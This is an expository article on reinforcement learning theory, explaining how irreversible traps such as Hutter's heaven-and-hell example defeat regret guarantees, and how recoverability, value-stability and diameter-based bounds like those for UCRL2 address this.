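# Traps, recoverability, and what regret and asymptotic optimality guarantees assume

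## What regret measures, and how a single trap defeats it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and uses what it has seen so far to choose its next action, aiming to collect as much reward as it can. At the start, it does not know how its environment responds to its actions. Learning theorists try to prove that the agent will do well anyway, and they usually measure its performance by *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment.

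Many algorithms have provably small regret, but most of the proofs assume that no mistake is irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point this out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, and add that the algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works. That is harmless for a program that picks headlines for a news site, but dangerous near a cliff edge. A *trap* is a situation after which the agent can never again obtain the reward that was available to it before, whatever it does. A single trap that the agent cannot foresee is enough to make small regret unattainable. The argument needs only two tiny environments and a line of algebra, but it depends on exactly which policy the agent is compared with and when the comparison starts.

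### The agent and its environment

The model runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and whose observations are camera and sensor data. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

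A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. Put together, they fix the probability of every possible history:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

The probability of a history is the product, over all its steps, of the chance that the policy picks the recorded action times the chance that the environment returns the recorded percept. $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the average over histories, weighted by these probabilities.

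Because the percept may depend on the whole history, an action at step 1 can affect rewards at step one million. Most research covers narrower kinds of environment. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest observation, called the *state*, and the latest action. In a multi-armed bandit, there is nothing to observe, and the reward depends only on the current action, called an *arm*.

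### Value and the effective horizon

An agent that runs forever may collect infinite total reward, so theorists weight future rewards. A discount function assigns to each step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ such that all the weights together have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

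$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big],$$

the weighted average of the rewards still to come. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps it between 0 and 1: an agent with reward 1 at every future step has value 1, and an agent with nothing ahead of it has value 0. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy can reach *from that history*. If the history contains a disaster, the optimal value already takes the disaster for granted.

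How far ahead does such an agent look? The effective horizon is the number of steps that hold all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

With geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1, the horizon doesn't depend on the agent's age. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is always 459 steps. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, it grows in proportion to the agent's age and is roughly $99t$ for the same $\varepsilon$. Leike also considers an intermediate choice, $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, for which the horizon grows like $\sqrt{t}$. The horizon matters for traps because it sets how long an agent can take to recover from a bad situation before the recovery time accounts for most of the remaining discount weight.

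### Classes, mixtures and posteriors

The agent does not know the true environment $\mu$. It has a finite or countably infinite class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments that it considers possible, and the theory assumes that $\mu$ is in $\mathcal{M}$. A guarantee for the class must hold in every member, since any of them might be the true environment.

A Bayesian agent also has a prior, a positive weight $w(\nu)$ for each environment, with weights that sum to 1. The weighted average

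$$\xi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu$$

is the Bayesian mixture, and it gives the agent's overall prediction of what it will see. After a history the agent revises the weights by Bayes' rule to the posterior

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(h_{<t})}{\xi(h_{<t})}.$$

Here $\nu(h_{<t})$ is the probability of the recorded percepts in environment $\nu$, given the actions the agent took. An environment gains weight if those percepts are more probable under it than under the mixture. Suppose two environments have weight 0.5 each, and the first percept has probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. The mixture gives that percept probability 0.5, so after the agent observes it, the first environment's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

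### Regret

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define the regret of a policy $\pi$ after $m$ steps in environment $\mu$ as

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big].$$

The first term is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve over $m$ steps in $\mu$, and the second is the agent's own expected total reward. Regret is never negative, because the maximum is taken over all policies, including the agent's. It is also undiscounted, so a reward at step 900 counts as much as one at step 1, even if the agent discounts. The policy with the highest expected total reward over $m$ steps may therefore differ from the one with the highest discounted value.

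In the first term, the maximum is taken over policies with $\mu$ held fixed, so the comparison policy is optimal for the true environment and has nothing to learn. Both sums begin at step 1, so the agent's mistakes never affect the comparison policy. Suppose an agent goes through a one-way door at step 10, leaving a room that gives a reward of 1 per step for one that gives 0.3. Even if the agent acts optimally from then on, its regret grows by 0.7 at every step, because the comparison policy stayed in the first room.

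Other definitions of regret are more lenient. *External regret* compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) notes that comparison with an optimal policy is the stronger requirement. Plaut and colleagues explain that in the standard model of online learning, the state may depend on the agent's earlier actions, but the optimal policy is evaluated on the sequence of states the agent went through. Once the agent has gone through the one-way door, the optimal policy is therefore also evaluated in the poorer room.

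Learning takes time, so nobody expects zero regret. The goal is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than $m$, so that the average loss per step $R_m/m$ tends to zero. For example, a regret of $\sqrt{m}$ is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per step. A regret of $m/2$ is not sublinear, because the average loss stays at half a unit per step however long the agent runs. Leike calls a class of problems *learnable* if some algorithm has a guarantee of sublinear regret on it. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) judges a policy over a whole class by its maximum regret, meaning its regret on the problem in the class where that regret is highest.

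### Heaven and hell

Marcus Hutter, whose theory of universal artificial intelligence studies agents in very large environment classes, devised the example that shows how a trap affects this target. It appears as "Heaven&Hell" in an early account of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and Leike takes it from Section 5.3.2 of Hutter's 2005 book.

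There are two actions, $a$ and $b$, and two environments, $\nu_a$ and $\nu_b$. In $\nu_a$, taking $a$ at the first step leads to heaven, with reward 1 at every step, including the first, and taking $b$ leads to hell, with reward 0 at every step. In $\nu_b$, $b$ leads to heaven and $a$ leads to hell. After the first step, the agent's actions have no effect. Both environments are deterministic Markov decision processes with three states (start, heaven and hell).

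Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues with deterministic agents. Whichever action the agent takes first, there is an environment in the pair for which that action is catastrophic, and its total reward there is 0 where it could have been $m$. An agent that tosses a coin fares no better in the worst case. Only the first action matters, so a single number describes any policy: the probability $p$ that it takes $a$ first. In $\nu_a$ the best policy collects $m$ and the agent expects $pm$. In $\nu_b$ the best policy again collects $m$ and the agent expects $(1-p)m$. Hence

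$$R_m(\pi, \nu_a) = (1-p)\,m, \qquad R_m(\pi, \nu_b) = p\,m.$$

The two regrets always add up to $m$, so the larger of them is at least $m/2$. For $m = 1000$:

| Probability $p$ of taking $a$ first | Regret in $\nu_a$ | Regret in $\nu_b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1000 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |

The regret of 100 in the middle row is an average over runs. Nine runs in ten lose nothing, and one in ten loses all 1000. Running the agent for longer does not reduce the average loss per step. At $m$ = 1,000,000, the same policy has regrets of 100,000 and 900,000, which are still 0.1 and 0.9 per step.

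No single policy therefore has sublinear regret in both environments, although each is easy to learn on its own. The policy that always takes $a$ has zero regret in $\nu_a$, and the policy that always takes $b$ has zero regret in $\nu_b$, so a class containing only one of these environments is trivially learnable, even though that environment still contains hell. The class containing both is not learnable. Neither is any larger class that includes them, such as the class of all computable environments, because a guarantee for the larger class would have to cover both. The argument places no limit on the agent's memory or computing power, so more of either would not change the result.

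A prior can lower the average regret, but not the worst-case regret. Suppose the agent gives $\nu_a$ the weight 0.9, so that taking $a$ is the sensible choice. If the prior matches how often each environment occurs, the regret averages $0.1m$, which is smaller than $m/2$ but still linear in $m$. In the environment with weight 0.1, the regret is $m$.

The agent still learns. Suppose the two environments have weight 0.5 each and the agent takes $a$. If the first reward is 0, which is impossible in $\nu_a$, the posterior for $\nu_b$ rises to 1. After one step the agent knows exactly which environment it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

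### The same trap with a warning

A small change to the example separates the effect of the trap from the effect of not knowing which action leads to it. The new version adds an opening step at which the agent's action has no effect and the reward is 0, but the observation is the letter of the bad action, "b" in $\nu_a$ and "a" in $\nu_b$. The choice between heaven and hell comes at step 2, with the same consequences as before. The policy "take the other letter" now collects $m-1$ in both environments. No policy can collect more, because the opening step gives no reward, so the regret is zero in both environments for every $m$.

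The trap is unchanged, and an agent that ignores the letter can still end up in hell forever. But the posterior now reaches 1 before the irreversible choice, whereas in the original pair it got there one step too late. So the absence of traps is not necessary for learning, although it is sufficient under the formal conditions that later work supplies. An agent can have little or no regret in an environment with traps if it can recognise each one without falling in.

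The warning has to be reliable, though. If the letter is right with probability 0.9 in each environment, the policy that heeds it has regret $0.1(m-1)$ in both, and no policy has a smaller worst-case regret. This is a fifth of the regret from blind guessing, but it still grows linearly with $m$, because a single noisy hint before a permanent choice leaves a fixed chance of losing all future reward.

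### Why bandits are forgiving

A two-armed bandit with the same rewards has no trap. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent is as uncertain about which is which as it was at the gates of heaven and hell. But here it can pull each arm once and stay with the better one. Its regret is then at most 1, whether it runs for a thousand steps or a billion, because the bad pull loses only one step's reward.

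An agent in this bandit can even repeat the mistake forever while its regret grows only logarithmically. Leike and colleagues describe a policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which makes 10 bad pulls over 1,000 steps and 20 over a million. If the rewards are noisy, the agent needs more pulls to tell the arms apart, and the worst-case regret for $K$ arms is of order at least $\sqrt{Km}$. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 1,400 for two arms and a million steps, or roughly a thousandth of a unit per step.

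Bandit problems are well behaved because the arms stay the same whatever the agent does. *Influential Bandits* (2025) studies a version in which pulling an arm changes how the arms behave later. If pulling some arm has irreversible consequences, sublinear regret is in general impossible. If the damage heals over time, the paper suggests, past mistakes may have only a limited long-term effect, and sublinear regret might be possible again. In its simulations on random instances, the proposed method's regret was typically roughly linear, though it grew more slowly on some easier instances. Whether sublinear regret is achievable seems to depend more on how long a mistake's effects last than on how much reward it loses at the time.

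### Two ways out

One response is to restrict the environments. Hutter singles out *passive* environments, in which the agent's output does not influence what happens next. Sequence prediction is the standard case: a wrong weather forecast loses a point but does not change the weather. A less drastic restriction is to consider only classes of environments in which the agent can always undo its mistakes, or classes in which danger comes with a warning. The latter can naturally include cases where the agent can ask someone who knows. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the example the "Heaven or Hell" problem and sort the known ways around it into three: assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, or let it ask for help. Prior knowledge and help both serve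 the same purpose as the letter in the opening step.

The other response is to change the criterion for judging the agent. Hutter proposed counting the steps at which the agent chooses worse than an informed agent would *on the history the agent has actually produced*. Under this count, the wrong turn into hell is one error out of $m$ steps, so the error rate tends to zero as $m$ grows. He thought this fairer, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value also closes, because both are 0 in hell.

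That is a real weakening, and Plaut and colleagues object that it counts an agent that has entered hell as successful, because all actions are equivalent from then on. They compare the agent to a robotic vehicle, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Hutter's defence is reasonable as a judgment about whether the agent is to blame, but it doesn't help anyone who has to live with the outcome. Restricting the environments also has a drawback, since the guarantee then covers only agents whose world satisfies the restriction.

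In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter noted that some classes of environments admit no policy whose average reward approaches the optimum in every member. He recognized that one could then look for a weaker property to prove, as he had done two years earlier, but he chose to keep the strong property and ask which classes allow it.

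## 2002 to 2008: policies that succeed wherever mistakes can be repaired

The strong property has a name from adaptive control theory, the study of controllers that adjust themselves to a system they do not know. Hutter calls a policy $\tilde{\pi}$ *self-optimizing* for a class $\mathcal{M}$ if its expected average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. In terms of regret,

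$$\frac{R_m(\tilde{\pi}, \nu)}{m} \to 0 \quad \text{as } m \to \infty, \text{ for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

This is sublinear regret in all the environments at once, except that the agent may know the number of steps $m$ in advance and use a different policy for each $m$.

### Hutter's conditional theorem

Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ for a mixture $\xi$ over that class. The proof is short. A policy's expected reward in the mixture is the weighted average of its expected rewards in the separate environments, and $\pi_\xi$ maximizes that average. The weighted average of its regrets is therefore no larger than that of $\tilde{\pi}$. Since regret is never negative, the term for the true environment $\mu$ cannot exceed the whole sum, and so

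$$R_m(\pi_\xi, \mu) \le \frac{1}{w(\mu)} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, R_m(\tilde{\pi}, \nu).$$

Suppose $\tilde{\pi}$ has regret of at most $\sqrt{m}$ in every environment, and $\mu$ has prior weight 0.01. The Bayes-optimal policy then has regret of at most $100\sqrt{m}$ in $\mu$, which is at most 0.1 per step after a million steps and 0.01 per step after a hundred million. A low prior weight makes the bound worse by a constant factor, but the regret per step still tends to zero.

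The argument does not show that $\tilde{\pi}$ exists. For a heaven-and-hell pair with equal weights, the right-hand side equals $m$ for every policy, so the bound is vacuous. The class of all computable environments contains such pairs and therefore fails the theorem's condition. AIXI is Hutter's Bayes-optimal agent for that class, and Hutter accepts that neither AIXI nor any other universal agent can be self-optimizing in general. He lists bandits, classification tasks, repeated games and prediction problems among the classes that meet the condition.

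He works through the case of *ergodic* Markov decision processes, by which he means those where some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. With finitely many states, this is equivalent to the process being communicating, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. A self-optimizing policy acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that is optimal for those estimates. If $m$ is a million, the random phase takes about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the time, and the estimates are off by roughly $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The losses from random exploration and from estimation error both shrink like $m^{-1/3}$, up to a constant that depends on the process. Random exploration works here because it never cuts the agent off from a state it will need later.

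To avoid fixing $m$ in advance, Hutter also proved a version for discounted value, which compares the agent with the optimum from the history the agent has reached. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) named this criterion strong asymptotic optimality. This version requires comparison policies that come close to the optimum in every environment of the class, starting from the history the Bayesian agent has produced. A comparison policy that does well on its own history is not enough, because the Bayesian agent may have explored less. Leike reports that the theorem's statement in Hutter's 2005 book is not explicit about this requirement and has caused great confusion.

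For ergodic processes, Hutter's comparison policies ignore the history and explore everything again. This loses almost no value if the effective horizon keeps growing, as it does with $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$. With geometric discounting, each new exploration phase takes up a fixed share of the horizon, and the proof fails.

### Recoverable environments

Exploring from scratch works in an ergodic process because no history puts any state out of reach. But an agent doesn't need to get back to the same state, only to the same level of reward. Ryabko and Hutter started from this observation in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006) and looked for conditions that make sense even when percepts depend on the whole history. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), they added a definition of recoverability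 and an analysis of permanent mistakes.

Their goal is the long-run average reward, without discounting, along almost every individual run. That average may not converge, so they distinguish its upper limit, the highest level it approaches again and again, from its lower limit. An average that swings forever between 0.5 and 1 has upper limit 1 and lower limit 0.5. For most of their results, they assume that some policy's average converges with probability 1 to a value $V^*_\nu$ and that no policy has a higher upper limit.

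Ryabko and Hutter call an environment *recoverable* if, after every history that can occur in it, some policy still attains with probability 1 the best upper limit available from the start. (A 2016 definition of the same name uses discounted value.) Every ergodic Markov decision process is recoverable, but the environments with hell are not. The definition places no limit on how long recovery may take.

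For any countable class of recoverable environments, a single policy can achieve the optimal upper limit of average reward in every environment in the class. The policy cycles through the class, considering each environment infinitely often. Each time, it acts optimally for that environment until the average reward comes close to the expected value or the evidence against the environment passes a threshold. The average therefore comes close to the optimum infinitely often, but nothing limits how far it falls in between.

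### How long recovery may take

A small example shows what is missing. An agent receives a reward of 1 at each of its first $k$ steps, then makes a mistake and receives 0 for the next $d$ steps, after which the reward returns to 1. At the end of the bad spell its average reward is $k/(k+d)$:

| Recovery time $d$ | Mistake at $k = 100$ | $k = 10{,}000$ | $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
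| $\sqrt{k}$ | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| $k/10$ | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| $k$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A single mistake doesn't change the long-run average, because its loss is finite. But a learner with infinitely many possible environments may have to keep testing them forever, and some of those tests will be mistakes. If $d = k/10$, every mistake pulls the average down to 0.909 or lower, however rare the mistakes are. If they are spaced very widely, the average climbs back towards 1 after each one, so its upper limit is 1, but its lower limit is still at most 0.909.

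If recovering from a mistake at step $k$ takes $d = \sqrt{k}$ steps, an agent that makes mistakes at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses at most about $3.4\sqrt{m}$ of reward in the first $m$ steps, or 0.34% of the reward in the first million. The recovery time may therefore grow without bound, provided that $d/k$ tends to zero. Even $d = k/\ln k$ grows slowly enough, although the average reward then improves very gradually. A mistake at step one million takes 72,000 steps to repair and lowers the average to 0.93.

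### Value-stability

Ryabko and Hutter build this speed limit into their main condition. An environment $\nu$ is *value-stable* if there are reference rewards $r^{\nu}_1, r^{\nu}_2, \dots$ and two functions $d_\nu(k, \varepsilon)$ and $\varphi_\nu(n, \varepsilon)$ such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, every step $k$ and every history $h_{<k}$, some policy $p$ satisfies

$$P\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r^{\nu}_i - \sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r^{p\nu}_i > d_\nu(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \;\Big|\; h_{<k}\Big) \le \varphi_\nu(n, \varepsilon) \quad \text{for all } n.$$

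The reference rewards can be thought of as the expected rewards of an agent that has acted optimally from the beginning, and their average must converge to $V^*_\nu$. The rewards $r^{p\nu}_i$ are those of a second agent that has acted arbitrarily for $k$ steps and then learns what the environment is. The inequality limits how far the second agent's rewards fall behind the first's from step $k$ on.

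The allowance $d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)$ covers the reward lost while recovering from past actions, and $d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)/k$ must tend to zero as $k$ grows. The term $n\varepsilon$ allows for random fluctuation. If $k = 10{,}000$, $d = \sqrt{k}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the latecomer may be 110 units of reward behind after another 1,000 steps. The probability of a larger gap is at most $\varphi_\nu(n,\varepsilon)$. The sum of $\varphi_\nu(n,\varepsilon)$ over all $n$ must be finite, so with probability 1 the gap exceeds $d_\nu(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon$ for only finitely many $n$. The bound $\varphi_\nu$ must also be the same for all histories, and Ryabko and Hutter show that their theorem fails without this condition.

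Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy, which here means that the policy's average reward converges to $V^*_\nu$ with probability 1 in each environment $\nu$ of the class. Unlike in Hutter's average-reward version, a single policy works for all time. The result also provides a way to check the condition that Hutter's theorem left open, and they note that value-stability is usually much easier to prove than the existence of a self-optimizing policy.

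### Alternating exploitation and exploration

The policy is easiest to understand when all the environments are deterministic. The agent lists them and takes the first one consistent with its history as its working hypothesis. It acts optimally for this hypothesis until its average reward is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the hypothesis's optimal value. Then it explores by picking the first consistent environment with a *higher* optimal value, called the rival, and acting optimally for that one.

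If the rewards fall too far short of what the rival predicts, the agent discards the rival and tries another. Otherwise it returns to the working hypothesis and repeats the comparison with a smaller $\varepsilon$. It cannot alternate between the same two environments forever, because no policy can attain the rival's higher average if the working hypothesis is true. The history therefore eventually contradicts one of them. After finitely many changes, the working hypothesis is the true environment or one indistinguishable from it given the agent's history.

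The agent never learns that its search is over, so it keeps testing rivals, and value-stability limits the reward lost in each test. Suppose the true environment pays 0.6 per step and a false rival has an optimal value of 0.9. The agent starts a test at step 10,000 and receives nothing. If the rival's allowance is $\sqrt{k} = 100$, the shortfall exceeds it after 112 steps (ignoring the small $\varepsilon$ term). By then the agent has lost about 67 units of reward, or 0.7% of a unit per step when averaged over all steps so far. For the same test at step one million, the average loss is 0.07%. With an allowance of $k/10$, it would be 6% at either time. Returning to the working hypothesis also takes time, and that hypothesis's own allowance limits this time in the same way. In the formal proof, the agent exploits for long enough before each test to make all these losses negligible, and it ends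 a test begun at step $k$ by step $3k$ at the latest.

In random environments, a run of bad luck can make the true environment look wrong. The agent therefore tracks the ratio $\nu(h_{<t})/\xi(h_{<t})$, which is an environment's posterior weight divided by its prior weight. It sets aside environments whose ratio falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold each time it abandons its working hypothesis. With probability 1 the true environment's ratio stays above some positive number, so the threshold eventually drops low enough to keep that environment under consideration.

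### What the condition covers

Ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states are value-stable because, from any state, the expected time to return to the states that an optimal policy visits is finite and does not depend on $k$. Prediction problems are value-stable too, because an agent that learns the true distribution can predict correctly from the next step on. Some *partially observable* processes, in which the agent does not see the underlying state, are also value-stable if the influence of the past fades quickly enough.

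To show that the condition applies more widely, Ryabko and Hutter construct a bandit with infinitely many arms. The agent can pull the current arm, move up one arm, or move down, and moving gives no reward. In general, this environment is not equivalent to any partially observable process with finitely many states. If "down" leads back to the first arm, the environment is value-stable. An optimal policy can climb so slowly that by step $t$ it is no higher than arm $\sqrt{t}$. After 10,000 aimless steps, an agent that knows the environment can therefore catch up with this policy by moving down once and up at most about 100 times.

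If "down" moves only one arm at a time, recovery can be too slow. Suppose the first arm always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. An agent that has moved up 10,000 times needs 10,000 moves to get back to the first arm. The environment is still recoverable, but it is not value-stable.

A separate example shows that linear recovery time can make learning impossible. The agent has two buttons, and in every environment of the class, button $a$ gives reward 1. In the environment $\nu_0$, button $b$ always gives 0. In $\nu_s$, for $s = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, button $b$ gives 2, but only after the agent has pressed $a$ at least $s$ times and has then pressed $b$ more times in a row than it has pressed $a$ in total. After 1,000 presses of $a$, testing whether $b$ gives 2 takes 1,001 presses of $b$ without reward, which halves the agent's average. Because $s$ may be larger than the number of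 times the agent has pressed $a$ so far, a policy that succeeds in every $\nu_s$ must repeat this test forever. In $\nu_0$, the tests repeatedly bring its average down to 1/2 or below, although always pressing $a$ would give an average of 1.

Removing $\nu_0$ makes the class learnable, even though none of the remaining environments is value-stable, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The restriction to countable classes also matters. Every deterministic predictor errs at every step on some sequence, so the uncountable class of all deterministic prediction problems has no self-optimizing policy, even though each problem in it is value-stable.

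### When some mistakes are permanent

Value-stability as defined above implies recoverability. To treat environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter change the target. They take the best average that the agent can still secure after each possible history, and define $W^*_\nu$ as the lowest of these values (strictly, their infimum). *Worst-case value-stability* is the same condition as before, but with reference rewards that average $W^*_\nu$ instead of $V^*_\nu$. This gives four results, all for countable classes:

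| Condition on each environment | What some policy achieves with probability 1 |
|---|---|
| Value-stable | The average converges to $V^*_\nu$ |
| Recoverable | The upper limit is the best available from the start |
| Worst-case value-stable | The lower limit is at least $W^*_\nu$ |
| A best upper limit exists after every history | The upper limit is at least the lowest of these |

Fast recovery keeps the agent's average reward near its target, rather than only returning to it from time to time. Recoverability determines how high that target is. If some mistakes can't be repaired, the agent can still learn to recover quickly from temporary losses, but it is guaranteed only the reward it could still attain after the worst possible mistake.

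In the earlier example of the one-way door, $W^*_\nu$ is 0.3, the reward in the poorer room, so an agent that walks through the door immediately satisfies the guarantee. In both heaven-and-hell environments, $W^*_\nu$ is 0, which every policy achieves. Ryabko and Hutter say their aim in such environments is to learn a policy that is optimal from some point on, but the theorem guarantees only $W^*_\nu$, even for an agent that has so far avoided every trap.

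## Regret bounds for Markov decision processes, and the connectivity they require

Ryabko and Hutter's theorems hold only in the limit, so they give no time by which the average reward must be close to its target. For Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, there are explicit bounds on the regret after any given number of steps. These bounds depend on how easily the agent can travel between states, and they weaken until they are useless as the way back from a bad state grows longer.

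A finite Markov decision process has $S$ states and $A$ actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives a random reward between 0 and 1 and moves the agent to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The agent sees which state it is in, but has to learn the rewards and the transition probabilities. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the regret after $T$ steps (earlier sections wrote $m$) as

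$$\Delta(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward that any policy achieves. The product $T\rho^*$ stands in for the best policy's expected total reward over $T$ steps. As *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, the two differ by at most a constant that does not grow with $T$. As before, the comparison follows the optimal policy along its own trajectory, not the learner's.

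### Degrees of connectivity

Whether small regret is possible depends on which states the agent can reach from which. Bartlett and Tewari (2009), in *REGAL*, distinguish several standard classes. The main ones, from the strictest to the most lenient, are these:

| Class | Condition | After a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps visiting every state | The agent gets back whatever it does |
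| Communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other | The agent can get back if it learns the way |
| Weakly communicating | One set of states is communicating, and the agent eventually leaves all other states for good under every policy | The best long-run average reward is unchanged |
| General | None | The best long-run average reward may have fallen for good |

Another condition, *unichain*, requires every policy to settle into a single set of recurring states. In the general case, often called *multichain*, a policy can have several sets of states that the agent never leaves once inside.

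Authors apply the word "ergodic" to different rows of this table, which causes confusion. Hutter uses it for communicating processes. The difference matters for traps because even a careless agent recovers in a strictly ergodic process, whereas an agent in a communicating process may have to find one particular sequence of actions to recover.

The heaven and hell example belongs in the last row. Its best average reward is 1 from heaven and 0 from hell. In a weakly communicating process, the best average reward cannot depend on the state like this. Bartlett and Tewari exclude such cases because the agent might be in a state from which it cannot reach the rewarding ones.

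### The diameter

A communicating process guarantees a way back, but the way may be long. Jaksch and colleagues measure its length by the *diameter*

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

The diameter $D$ of a Markov decision process is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. It is finite exactly when the process is communicating. When $D$ is finite, the agent can recover from a mistake in at most $D$ expected steps, however late the mistake occurs, whereas value-stability allows recovery to take longer for later mistakes.

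### How UCRL2 works

Jaksch and colleagues based their UCRL2 algorithm on *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding process consistent with its data, and it either collects the reward it expected or gathers data that rule that process out. UCRL2 divides time into episodes for planning only, so the agent starts each episode in the state where the last one ended. Each episode has four steps.

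1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, $N(s,a)$, and estimates the mean rewards and the transition probabilities $\hat p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ from the observed frequencies.
2. It forms a confidence set containing every process whose rewards and transition probabilities lie close enough to the estimates. At step $t$, a candidate $\tilde p$ qualifies if the absolute differences between its probabilities and the estimates add up to at most $\sqrt{14S\log(2At/\delta)/N(s,a)}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure.
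3. It searches this set for the process with the highest achievable average reward, along with a nearly optimal policy for it. The calculation treats the transition probabilities as a further choice open to the agent, who picks an action and, within the confidence limits, also its consequences.
4. It follows that policy until, for some state and action, the visits in this episode equal all earlier visits. Then it plans again.

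An example with two states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$ shows how wide the confidence sets are. If the agent has tried an action 1,000 times by step 10,000, the optimistic process can add up to 0.31 to the estimated probability that the action leads to the better state. If the agent has tried it 100,000 times by step one million, the process can add at most 0.04. The stopping rule limits the number of planning episodes in those million steps to at most 83.

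### Where the diameter enters the bounds

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 satisfies

$$\Delta(T) \le 34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

for every $T > 1$ and from any starting state. $D$ enters the proof through a comparison of states. Let $u(s)$ be the highest expected reward over the next $i$ steps from state $s$ in the optimistic process. Suppose some state $s''$ were worth more than $D$ units more than $s'$. An agent in $s'$ could travel to $s''$ in at most $D$ steps on average and then behave as if it had started there. Since no step pays more than 1, it would miss at most $D$ units of reward on the way, which contradicts the assumption. All the values $u(s)$ therefore lie within a range of width $D$. The argument carries over to the optimistic process because, with high probability, the choices open to the agent there include the true transition probabilities.

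This range limits how much reward the agent can lose through errors about transitions. If the optimistic probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of $x$, the agent overestimates the value of its next state by at most $xD/2$. The error $x$ is of order $\sqrt{S/N(s,a)}$, and summing $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ over all visits gives a term of order $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying $D$, $\sqrt{S}$ and $\sqrt{SAT}$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

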